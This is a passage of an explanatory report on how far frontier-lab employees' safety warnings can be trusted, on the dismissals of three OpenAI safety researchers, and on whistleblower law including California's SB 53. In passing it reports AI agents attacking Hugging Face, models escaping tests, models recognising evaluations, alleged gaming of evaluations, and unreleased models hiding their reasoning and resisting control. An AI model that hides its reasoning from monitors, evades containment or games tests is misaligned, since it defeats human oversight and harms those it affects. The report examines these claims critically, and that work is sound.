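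The claims about containment are harder to assess. Mills does not say how many of her sources ran the tests and how many heard about them from colleagues. If 20 people have read the same alarming test report, their agreement is good evidence that the report exists but adds little evidence about the model. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model they do not have, and OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, one of its outside assessors, bars publication of results about internal-only models. The review of the Hugging Face breach was also limited. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and provided data covering only one week.

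### Manipulated tests

The allegation that laboratories manipulate tests rests on less evidence than the others. Gladstone cited one expert with "direct knowledge" of a laboratory's practices, who judged that the laboratory was gaming its evaluations by training models to pass them.

If true, this is more serious than a complaint about rushed work, because it means a company deceived the people who relied on its results. But Gladstone named neither the expert nor the laboratory. An auditor could check the training data for test questions, but would first need to know which company to audit. The public evidence since then mostly concerns models that recognize when they are being tested. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Anthropic's own figures on test recognition support him.

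In 2024, Kokotajlo said that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. The claim is secondhand but specific enough to check against the companies' approval records.

### Executives' incentives

Jeremie Harris of Gladstone told TIME it was "difficult to overstate" how concerned some laboratory employees were about the way management's incentives shaped key decisions. He said the people who followed the risks most closely were often the most worried. Many hesitated to speak publicly because they expected to lose influence over future decisions.

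In June 2024, 11 current or former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter known as "Right to Warn". Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, they were among the few people who could hold AI companies "accountable to the public". They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism.

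Some signatories went further in interviews with The New York Times, saying that OpenAI was putting profits and growth first. Kokotajlo accused it of "recklessly racing" to build AGI. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems". Platformer found the specific charges thin and complained that such letters rarely explain what safe development would look like in practice, but noted that confidentiality agreements might have prevented the signatories from saying more. OpenAI had already said it was removing some of the harsher language from its agreements, which supports the letter's central complaint.

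In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation that drew on secret memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes Dario Amodei took while working at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. The investigation alleged that Altman had repeatedly given low priority to safety commitments he championed in public. The documents are better evidence than memories of old meetings. But Sutskever had backed the board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023, and Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival, so both had reasons to judge Altman harshly.

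Several employees of frontier companies told Mills in November that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Researchers and other staff feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Employees are in a good position to know what an executive decided, but they usually have to infer why. An executive may refuse to delay a test out of greed or because he thinks the risk is small. The companies have also made some costly decisions in favor of caution. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised concerns, although by then it was under heavy public pressure.

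### The pace of development

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years. He wrote that the race to AGI was "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" and that no laboratory had solved alignment. He was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to need retirement savings.

Adler argued in this post that the laboratories were stuck in a "bad equilibrium", in which even a laboratory that wanted to be careful would have to speed up because others could cut corners to catch up with it. He did not accuse OpenAI of any particular failure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found much the same view of this competition among laboratory leaders 18 months later.

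On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were concerned that companies might soon automate AI research itself, with hard-to-predict effects on the speed of progress. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause.

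A copy of the signatory list made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), contains 1,134 signatures:

| Employer | Signatures at launch |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |

The number of signatories had passed 1,200 by the next day, and Korbak and colleagues later counted 394 from OpenAI. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies.

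These numbers are strong evidence that concern about the pace has spread far beyond a few people who resigned. But the request is mild enough that someone could sign it either because they expected a catastrophe or just because they thought it sensible to have a way to slow down. The signatories include a recruiter and an account executive as well as the heads of research teams, so not all of them had special knowledge. Signing probably took little courage at Anthropic, where the chief executive had also signed, though almost a quarter of all signatories still withheld their names.

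Jacob Coxon had signed the statement as an Anthropic employee. On September 8 he announced his resignation on X, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as writing that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement.

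Coxon's criticism of Anthropic was narrower than his post might suggest. He told Axios, in an interview titled *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and China, sometimes excessive, helped people justify pressing ahead. His testimony is therefore firsthand evidence of the pressure to race, but not evidence that Anthropic had already cut corners.

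### Employees who disagree

Not everyone inside the laboratories shares these fears. Some of the insiders in Mills's report believed that the problem of controlling advanced models could be fixed. Yann LeCun dismissed fears of an AI takeover while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back, and in 2024 Platformer wrote that most seemed content under his leadership. Their support for him is weak evidence about safety because their shares stood to be worth millions of dollars if the company succeeded commercially.

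Korbak and colleagues also wrote that until their dismissal they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that OpenAI had encouraged them to consult independent safety organizations. Their account partly conflicts with the view that the company silenced its critics. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring were evidently able to raise their concern too, but they complained that nobody acted on it.

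We know much less about the employees who have said nothing. No frontier laboratory appears to have published a survey of its staff's views on safety, and signatures on a statement are a poor substitute. If 500 of a company's 5,000 employees sign, the other 90% might disagree, might never have read the statement, or might be afraid to sign. Employees who think the warnings are exaggerated also have little reason to resign over it or call a reporter.

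A useful survey would be anonymous and run by an outside organization. It would ask about events as well as opinions, for example whether, in the past year, the employee had seen a manager shorten a safety test to meet a launch date. If 2% of the relevant staff said yes, the company would have a few incidents to investigate. If 40% did, that would suggest that shortening tests was normal practice.

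### How much the testimony proves

Later evidence has supported several of the claims that outsiders could check, but it cannot yet settle the largest predictions.

| Claim | Can it be checked? | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory could not adequately contain an AGI (Gladstone source, 2024) | Only in part, because the laboratory is unnamed | Models escaped tests at several companies in 2026. Nobody has built an AGI to contain |
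| A laboratory games its evaluations (Gladstone source, 2024) | Yes, with its training records, but the laboratory is unnamed | None made public about this case |
| Safety at OpenAI had lost out to products (Leike, 2024) | Partly, from budgets, staffing and internal documents | The New Yorker's documents support it. OpenAI has since held back some models |
| Agreements stop employees from warning the public (Right to Warn, 2024) | Yes, from the contracts | OpenAI said it was removing some of the terms |
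| OpenAI did not properly monitor new models in testing (two employees, 2026) | Yes, from emails and logs | OpenAI's report on the breach largely confirms it |
| Unreleased models hide their reasoning and resist control (Axios sources, November 2026) | Yes, by an evaluator with access | Tests of Astra support part of it. There is no public test of the unreleased models |
| The race could end in human extinction (Adler, 2025, and Coxon, 2026) | Not in advance | The 2026 incidents support some steps in the argument but give no probability |

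The table includes only well-known warnings, so it probably makes employees look more accurate than they are. Newspapers would rarely report a mistaken complaint about a test that went well.

Employees' main advantage is their access to internal information. Robinson knew how OpenAI prepared its safety reports, and Korbak had studied why Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. But Adler's and Coxon's forecasts depend on political and technical questions that nobody at a laboratory can answer from direct observation.

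Self-selection makes it hard to tell how common a view is. If only 1% of 5,000 employees thought their company should stop training new models, a persistent reporter could still find 50 people to say so. More than two dozen sources can therefore show that a serious internal debate exists, but not that most employees are on one side of it. Self-selection matters less for a claim about a specific event. One employee can prove that executives received a warning by producing the email, even if no colleague agrees with the warning.

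Anonymity protects people who would otherwise say nothing, and documents can make up for much of what readers lose by not knowing the source. A reader does not need to know who wrote to OpenAI's executives if a reporter has seen the messages and the company later describes the same weakness in its own investigation. Readers of Gladstone's report had neither the names nor any documents.

Many safety researchers also joined the laboratories because they already thought that AI could be catastrophic. They talk to one another and read the same arguments, so their warnings are not independent of one another. A change in their opinions is more informative because their long-held beliefs cannot explain it. AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories began to shift in June 2026 as internal tests revealed more capable and persistent models. IBTimes UK's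 *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* rightly cautions that this is only his personal experience. Regular surveys of employees could test his claim.

### Does alarm advertise the product?

Skeptics suspect that talk of extinction is meant to make AI products seem all-powerful. This suspicion is reasonable when applied to companies, because a laboratory that calls its model dangerous also signals to customers and investors that the model is very capable. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the laboratories "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks ignoring them would be foolish.

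Coxon seems unlikely to have exaggerated the power of Anthropic's models for profit. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and he resigned after four. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he accused that company too of gambling with people's lives, which was unlikely to raise its value.

The value of his forfeited shares is not public, and he may have gained in other ways, since his post received more than 115 million views. But giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said. It does not make his forecast more accurate, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

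The sources for the November report had less to gain from publicity than the skeptics suppose. Anthropic had gone public by then, and its shares fell below their offering price in premarket trading on the day the article appeared, though the drop may have been unrelated. A report that a company may never be able to sell its best models is more likely to frighten investors than to attract them, so employees who still held shares had a financial reason to keep quiet.

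## Contracts, equity and dismissals

An employee who warns about safety risks may lose their shares or be dismissed, and their contract may forbid the warning itself. Even if they keep their job, colleagues may stop inviting them to important meetings.

### What an employee risks

A confidentiality duty bars an employee from revealing the company's secrets, while a non-disparagement agreement bars criticism of the company, even criticism based entirely on public facts. Suppose a former employee reads a laboratory's published safety report and says on television that the tests were too short. She may have broken a non-disparagement agreement even though she revealed no secret. If she has signed only a confidentiality agreement, she can make the criticism but cannot disclose the internal schedule that would prove it.

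Laboratories pay staff partly in shares, which usually vest over several years, meaning that employees gradually earn the right to keep them. An engineer granted $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years normally keeps $1 million and loses $3 million if she leaves after one year, whether she resigns or the company dismisses her. Many companies use unvested shares to keep people from leaving, but they also make dismissal more frightening. A threat to take back the $1 million she has already earned is harder to explain as an ordinary way of keeping staff.

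Vested shares can also be hard to sell. A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees usually have to wait for a sale that the company organizes, and the company can decide who takes part. A critic could own shares worth millions on paper and be unable to sell them. A stock-market listing weakens the company's control, since shareholders can sell to anyone after an initial waiting period. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, a week after Anthropic did, according to Grinstein's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026).

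Dismissal can make it hard to find other work. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, studied six people who had raised concerns under their own names at AI and technology companies. One still works for the same company, and another won two legal cases but remains unemployed. AIWI chose the six from more than 70 cases, so the study doesn't show how often speaking out ends a career.

People who joined a laboratory to make AI safer may care more about losing influence than losing money. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Managers can apply this kind of pressure without a contract, and it leaves little evidence because they can stop consulting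 a researcher without giving a reason.

Anonymity protects employees less than they might hope. AIWI relays a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and used it to identify who had seen the information in leaked news stories. Suppose a story contains three facts, each known to 4% of 5,000 employees. If access to each fact were independent, we would expect fewer than one employee to know all three. In practice whole teams read the same documents, so the search might produce 30 names. The leaker might not be among them if a colleague had told them the facts in person.

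### The exit agreements of 2024

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. His refusal put nearly $2 million in vested shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). AIWI puts this at 85% of his family's net worth.

He first described his decision publicly on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who work on AI safety, and the press then picked up the story. Anyone who had signed would have had trouble exposing the agreement, because complaining about it would itself be criticizing OpenAI. The terms were therefore most likely to come to light through someone willing to risk losing the money, and a harsh contract can stay hidden for years if nearly everyone signs.

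After the press coverage, OpenAI said it would release past employees from the agreements, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. It is less clear whether it released all of them. AIWI cites a LessWrong post claiming that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. The rest may also have been released, since former employees have little reason to announce it.

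Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, credited the company for the change but wrote that staff might still fear other forms of retaliation, such as dismissal or lawsuits. The change removed the ban on criticism but left confidentiality duties in place. The signatories also complained about those duties, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Two of the 13 signatories came from Google DeepMind, so the complaint about confidentiality was not confined to OpenAI. The signatories did not publish DeepMind's contracts with the letter, so readers cannot compare the two companies' wording.

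### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In summer 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. Their lawyers also wrote to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, on July 1. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, obtained a copy of the letter from whistleblowers.

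The SEC could take an interest because its rules forbid companies, including private ones, to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (Luskin, 2024) lists four alleged violations. Luskin worked for the law firm that represented the whistleblowers, so the list is their side of the case.

| Alleged term | Effect on an employee |
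|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clause with no exception for reports to the SEC | A report to the regulator could break the contract |
| Company consent required before giving confidential information to federal authorities | The employee would have to alert the company first |
| Confidentiality covering the agreement itself | The employee might be unable to show anyone an unlawful clause |
| Waiver of whistleblower awards | The employee would give up money that Congress intended as an incentive to report |

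The second term is the most worrying for safety, because a company that learns of a report can prepare its answer or dismiss the employee before an official reads it.

The lawyers asked the SEC to make OpenAI tell all current and former employees that the improper terms were void. They also wanted fines even for violations that a company had already corrected, which mattered because OpenAI had begun to change its agreements. The SEC had set a precedent in 2015, when it sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to fix the wording.

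Grassley (2024) followed up on August 1 by asking Altman for the revised agreements, the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023, and every employee request to disclose information to federal authorities. If OpenAI required its consent for such disclosures, it should have had records of the requests. But an answer of zero would be ambiguous, because employees might not have wanted to talk to the government or might have been afraid to ask.

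The status of the complaint is unclear. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential and can close one without an announcement, so its silence does not show whether it rejected the complaint, investigated it or is still considering it. It remains an allegation that the 2024 terms were illegal.

### Two earlier dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers who had worked on its Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which cites a report in The Information, the company had first investigated internally, but it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

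Aschenbrenner disputes the allegation. He says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says human resources gave him an official warning for sending board members his memo about security and Chinese espionage. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's claim that the department called such worries racist and unconstructive. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI questioned him before his dismissal about his views on safety, the Superalignment team's loyalty and his conduct when the board tried to remove Altman.

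The two sides seem to agree that a document left the company, but they disagree about how sensitive it was. An independent reader could judge that from the document itself. Questions about loyalty are harder to justify in a leak inquiry, though there may be an innocent explanation. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* describes months of leaks around the attempt to remove Altman, and a January 2024 job listing for an "insider risk investigator". Someone tracing those leaks would have had reason to ask about the board. The alleged warning over the memo is more troubling, because employees should be able to tell a board about a security weakness.

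In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI denied any connection between her objections and the dismissal, and accused her of "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. They campaign for stronger whistleblower laws but concede that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation.

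Knowing when the male employee complained would help in her case. If he did so before she objected to the launch, her objection cannot have prompted the complaint, though it might have made managers less lenient with her. If he complained afterwards, an investigator would want to know whether anyone had encouraged him. Her warnings were not about mass casualties, but a colleague worried about a dangerous model could still draw a lesson from what happened to her.

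### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

The fullest account of the October 2026 dismissals is a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That summer Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were worried about new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

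By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about it, he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Meanwhile, Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

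On September 1 The Information published a story claiming that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Within weeks OpenAI told its staff that it was investigating a leak. Security officers called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the officers named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. The officers found that some of those chats were set to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

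The Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said at the time that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The researchers replied on October 8 with an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and with posts about their individual cases.

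| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job | Has not linked the dismissals to METR |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
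| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked for the access to end, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

OpenAI answered the letter on October 9. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the inquiry had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would keep being "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe the violations.

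Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a similar accusation from Balesni, that the three had lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". But Balesni later said part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. That explanation deserves more attention than it has had, because a company under great strain could dismiss people unfairly without meaning to punish them for their opinions.

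Wiblin thinks the differing reasons and simultaneous meetings make OpenAI's justification look like a pretext. The timing is weak evidence, since a company that has decided to dismiss three people may not want the first to warn the others. Three people who had broken different rules would also be given different reasons. OpenAI's position on Wang is harder to explain. She says the company dismissed her over access to an email account, but it now says it had no problem with the access. It may have objected to what she did with the information, but she says she shared it with nobody.

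Nobody has publicly established who spoke to The Information. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to it. Korbak and colleagues say they were not the source either, and that the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. That is a plausible reason not to leak, though publicity can also help a campaign. They also mention a rumor that one of them had shared a memo written for the board, and say OpenAI never raised this with them. It remains unknown what information OpenAI thinks left the company, who received it and whether it did any harm. Constantin reports that twenty House Democrats have asked what the three shared, and with whom.

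### Why a laboratory might be right to dismiss a safety researcher

The Ding conviction shows that espionage at the laboratories is real. On September 30, the day before the Journal's first report, OpenAI's staff found the recorder hidden in its conference room. The discovery came too late to have prompted the phone checks, but the company already had reason to know that people wanted its secrets.

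A model's architecture is also especially hard to keep secret. RAND has warned that a short conversation can reveal part of a training method, and it can reveal part of an architecture too. Anthropic excluded model architectures from what its staff may tell METR because it considered them likely to leak.

Safety researchers often need access to unreleased models, monitoring systems and incident records, so confidentiality rules have to cover them too. If their role exempted them from leak inquiries, a foreign intelligence service would try to place agents on the safety team. A researcher who leaks for admirable reasons may still help a competitor copy a design that is hard to monitor. OpenAI could reasonably expect staff to discuss confidential material only on channels it can later examine, which rules out self-deleting messages.

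The company can also argue that it tolerated a great deal of dissent. Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, but so had Pachocki, and OpenAI itself had endorsed it. The three researchers agree that they could disagree openly until their dismissal. OpenAI had many earlier opportunities to punish them for their opinions if it had wanted to.

This case depends on facts that OpenAI has not disclosed. The disappearing messages, for instance, are weak evidence on their own. A leaker would want to use them, but Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they protect secrets if someone steals a phone. They would be good evidence against the researchers only if innocent colleagues rarely used the setting. OpenAI could find out how many of its staff who talk to outside experts use it.

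### What unclear rules cost

Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was working out its rules for the METR investigation while the investigation was under way. They say they followed the norms of the time, and that everyone at the company now has to guess "where the line is". Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to ensure that outsiders could not see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Such disputes are normal, but if managers had not settled this one, an employee had to decide each day what to tell METR and might learn only later that he had said too much.

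Employees in that position have good reason to say as little as possible. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks a frank talk with an auditor carries a 1% chance of dismissal. The talk costs her $20,000 on average, before counting lost salary, and she gains nothing from it personally. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI has not told the remaining staff exactly what the three did wrong, so the fear he describes would be sensible even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals.

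*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch and two co-authors, 2026) points to the awkward timing of the dismissals, which became public less than three weeks after Altman promised evaluators employee-like access and two days after OpenAI signed the White House Accord. Koch also co-wrote the Tech Policy Press article with Sayidali and Ganz, so the two pieces should not count as independent criticism.

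Anthropic's arrangement with METR offers a clearer model. Its employees may discuss any subject that isn't on a list of exceptions, so an engineer knows what to leave out. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo is also fairly clear, but it bars conversations by default. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorized, so other employees know they can't discuss anything with Apollo.

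Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations. A useful rule would name the approved channels, the forbidden subjects, and a person who could approve borderline disclosures in writing. It would also help the company, because employees who broke it could no longer claim they were unsure what was allowed.

### Telling retaliation from discipline

An investigator with access to OpenAI's files could start with the written policy. The company's case would be much stronger if the policy clearly banned using Signal with METR's staff before Korbak did so, and if he had read it. The case would be weaker if a manager knew about the chats and raised no objection. There should also be a record of Balesni's authorization to speak to Greenblatt, such as an email stating what Balesni could discuss.

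The most revealing comparison would be between the dismissed employees and those who did the same thing but kept their jobs. Suppose 40 employees had exchanged disappearing messages with outside researchers, and ten of them were known critics of the company. If OpenAI dismissed three of the 40 at random, the chance that all three were critics would be about 1%. Dismissing three critics would therefore suggest selective punishment, unless they had shared something more sensitive than the others. The Journal reports that OpenAI questioned other employees in the same inquiry, so the company's files probably contain some of the information needed for this comparison.

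Motive is harder to establish because a company can have two at once. A manager may find a genuine breach and be glad of a reason to dismiss an employee he has considered a nuisance for months. The investigator would then have to determine whether the company would have dismissed a more agreeable employee for the same breach. The investigator might find the answer in messages among the people who made the decision, especially those sent before the leak inquiry began.

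Outsiders rarely see the details of these dismissals. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which protects witnesses and the people it dismisses as well as the company. To prove that a researcher revealed a secret design, OpenAI might have to reveal part of it. The researchers would also struggle to prove their innocence, because Korbak received no written explanation and many of the messages may no longer exist. Sayidali and colleagues write that companies use agreements signed in advance to send disputes to private arbitration, where the public cannot follow them. An outside assessor could examine the files without publishing any secrets, but none of the four assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November covers how it treats its employees.

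## What the law protects when an employee speaks

Most American employees work at will, meaning an employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. A laboratory can therefore dismiss an engineer for warning about a dangerous model unless a whistleblower law protects that warning. Protection depends on who gave the warning, what it was about and who received it.

### What an employee has to prove

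Suppose a laboratory dismisses an engineer who told a regulator that the company had hidden an accident. To win a retaliation claim, she usually has to establish six things:

1. The law covers her. Some laws protect only employees, so a contractor doing the same work would have no claim.
2. She disclosed something the law protects, such as a suspected crime.
3. She told someone the law lists as a permitted recipient, such as a regulator or her manager.
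4. The company took an adverse act against her, such as dismissal, demotion or blacklisting.
5. Her disclosure helped cause that act.
6. The law provides a remedy, such as her job back or money.

Under most whistleblower laws, an employee who makes an honest mistake can still be protected if she had reasonable grounds for her belief.

The fifth element is often the hardest to prove, because a company can nearly always name another reason for a dismissal. California's law on frontier AI therefore divides the burden of proof, according to FindLaw. The employee has to show that her warning was more likely than not a contributing factor, but she does not have to show that it was the only one. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons.

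### Dangers that break no law

The second element causes the most trouble in AI because most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and a company can train a dangerous model without breaking any law. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter criticizes ordinary whistleblower protections for this reason.

The United States has no single whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but Sayidali and colleagues note that it covers only government employees. A federal scientist who tests a laboratory's model could therefore have broader protection than the engineer who built it. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required a catastrophe to be looming for a danger to count as substantial and specific.

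Private-sector employees must rely on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing. Securities law is the most useful of these for laboratory staff. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, even if they report it only to a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act offers stronger remedies, but since a 2018 Supreme Court decision it has protected only people who report to the SEC. The SEC can also pay whistleblowers part of the penalties it collects.

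These laws protect a safety warning only if it is also a warning that investors were deceived. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) advises American employees that they may qualify for protection if their information shows that the company materially misled shareholders. An engineer might qualify if her company told investors that it monitored all its training runs and she knew that it did not. She would have little to report if the company had said nothing about monitoring. Anthropic's stock-market listing helps its employees because a public company is subject to Sarbanes-Oxley and has to tell investors much more about its risks.

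Another federal law, the False Claims Act, lets a person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and share in what the government recovers, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains. It could apply if a laboratory lied about its security to win a federal contract, but it would not apply to an honest company that was taking a terrible risk.

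California's general whistleblower law covers every employee in the state, but only for reports of legal violations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that New York's law is broader because it also covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health and safety, even if the danger is to only one person. But New York's law would not help the many frontier laboratory employees who work in California.

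### What SB 53 added

California partly closed this gap in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. It protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not use a contract to prevent such a report.

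These protections apply only to a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety, and perhaps anyone in information security, but a court could read the definition much more narrowly. An engineer who trains models might not qualify, even after noticing that nobody monitors them. SB 53 does not protect contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis. LawAI considers this a serious omission because laboratories often hire contractors to test their models.

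The employee must also reasonably believe that the danger meets the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A warning that a model could cause hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not qualify. A warning about a cyberattack that a person directed would not qualify either, however large the attack, because the law covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Few engineers could estimate casualties well enough to know whether they were protected, and LawAI fears that this uncertainty will discourage reports.

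SB 53 helps the rest of the staff less directly. Large developers now have to follow their published safety frameworks and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking a safety promise can therefore violate state law, and any California employee may report such a violation to a manager or the government under the general whistleblower law. Employees can safely report more when a company's promises are precise, which gives the company a reason to keep its framework vague.

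A large developer must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must tell the person who made the report each month what it has found and done, and share reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. It does not have to show a report to an officer or director accused in it. These rules should make it harder for managers to keep a warning from the board. However, an ordinary email to an executive, like the one two OpenAI employees sent about monitoring, may not start this process.

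An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, have their identity exposed, and have no claim under this part of the law. It also warns that a company could often work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and that SB 53 does not expressly forbid the company from trying.

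In January 2026, LawAI knew of only one company, OpenAI, that publicly met SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer. LawAI also counted xAI as a frontier developer, but one below the revenue threshold for a large developer. Other companies may have passed the thresholds since, but an employee could not be sure that SB 53 applied to her company without knowing how much computation it had used.

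An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees, and a court can order the company to reverse the retaliation while the case continues. When deciding whether to do so, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would scare other employees out of speaking up. State fines are capped at $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit for damages would be a far greater deterrent.

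Some early supporters of the law were disappointed. One told the San Francisco Public Press, for its article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that legislators had "winnowed down" the provisions to certain people and certain threats. Her criticism is fair for catastrophic risks, but every employee has the right to report broken safety promises.

### The European directive and the AI Office's inbox

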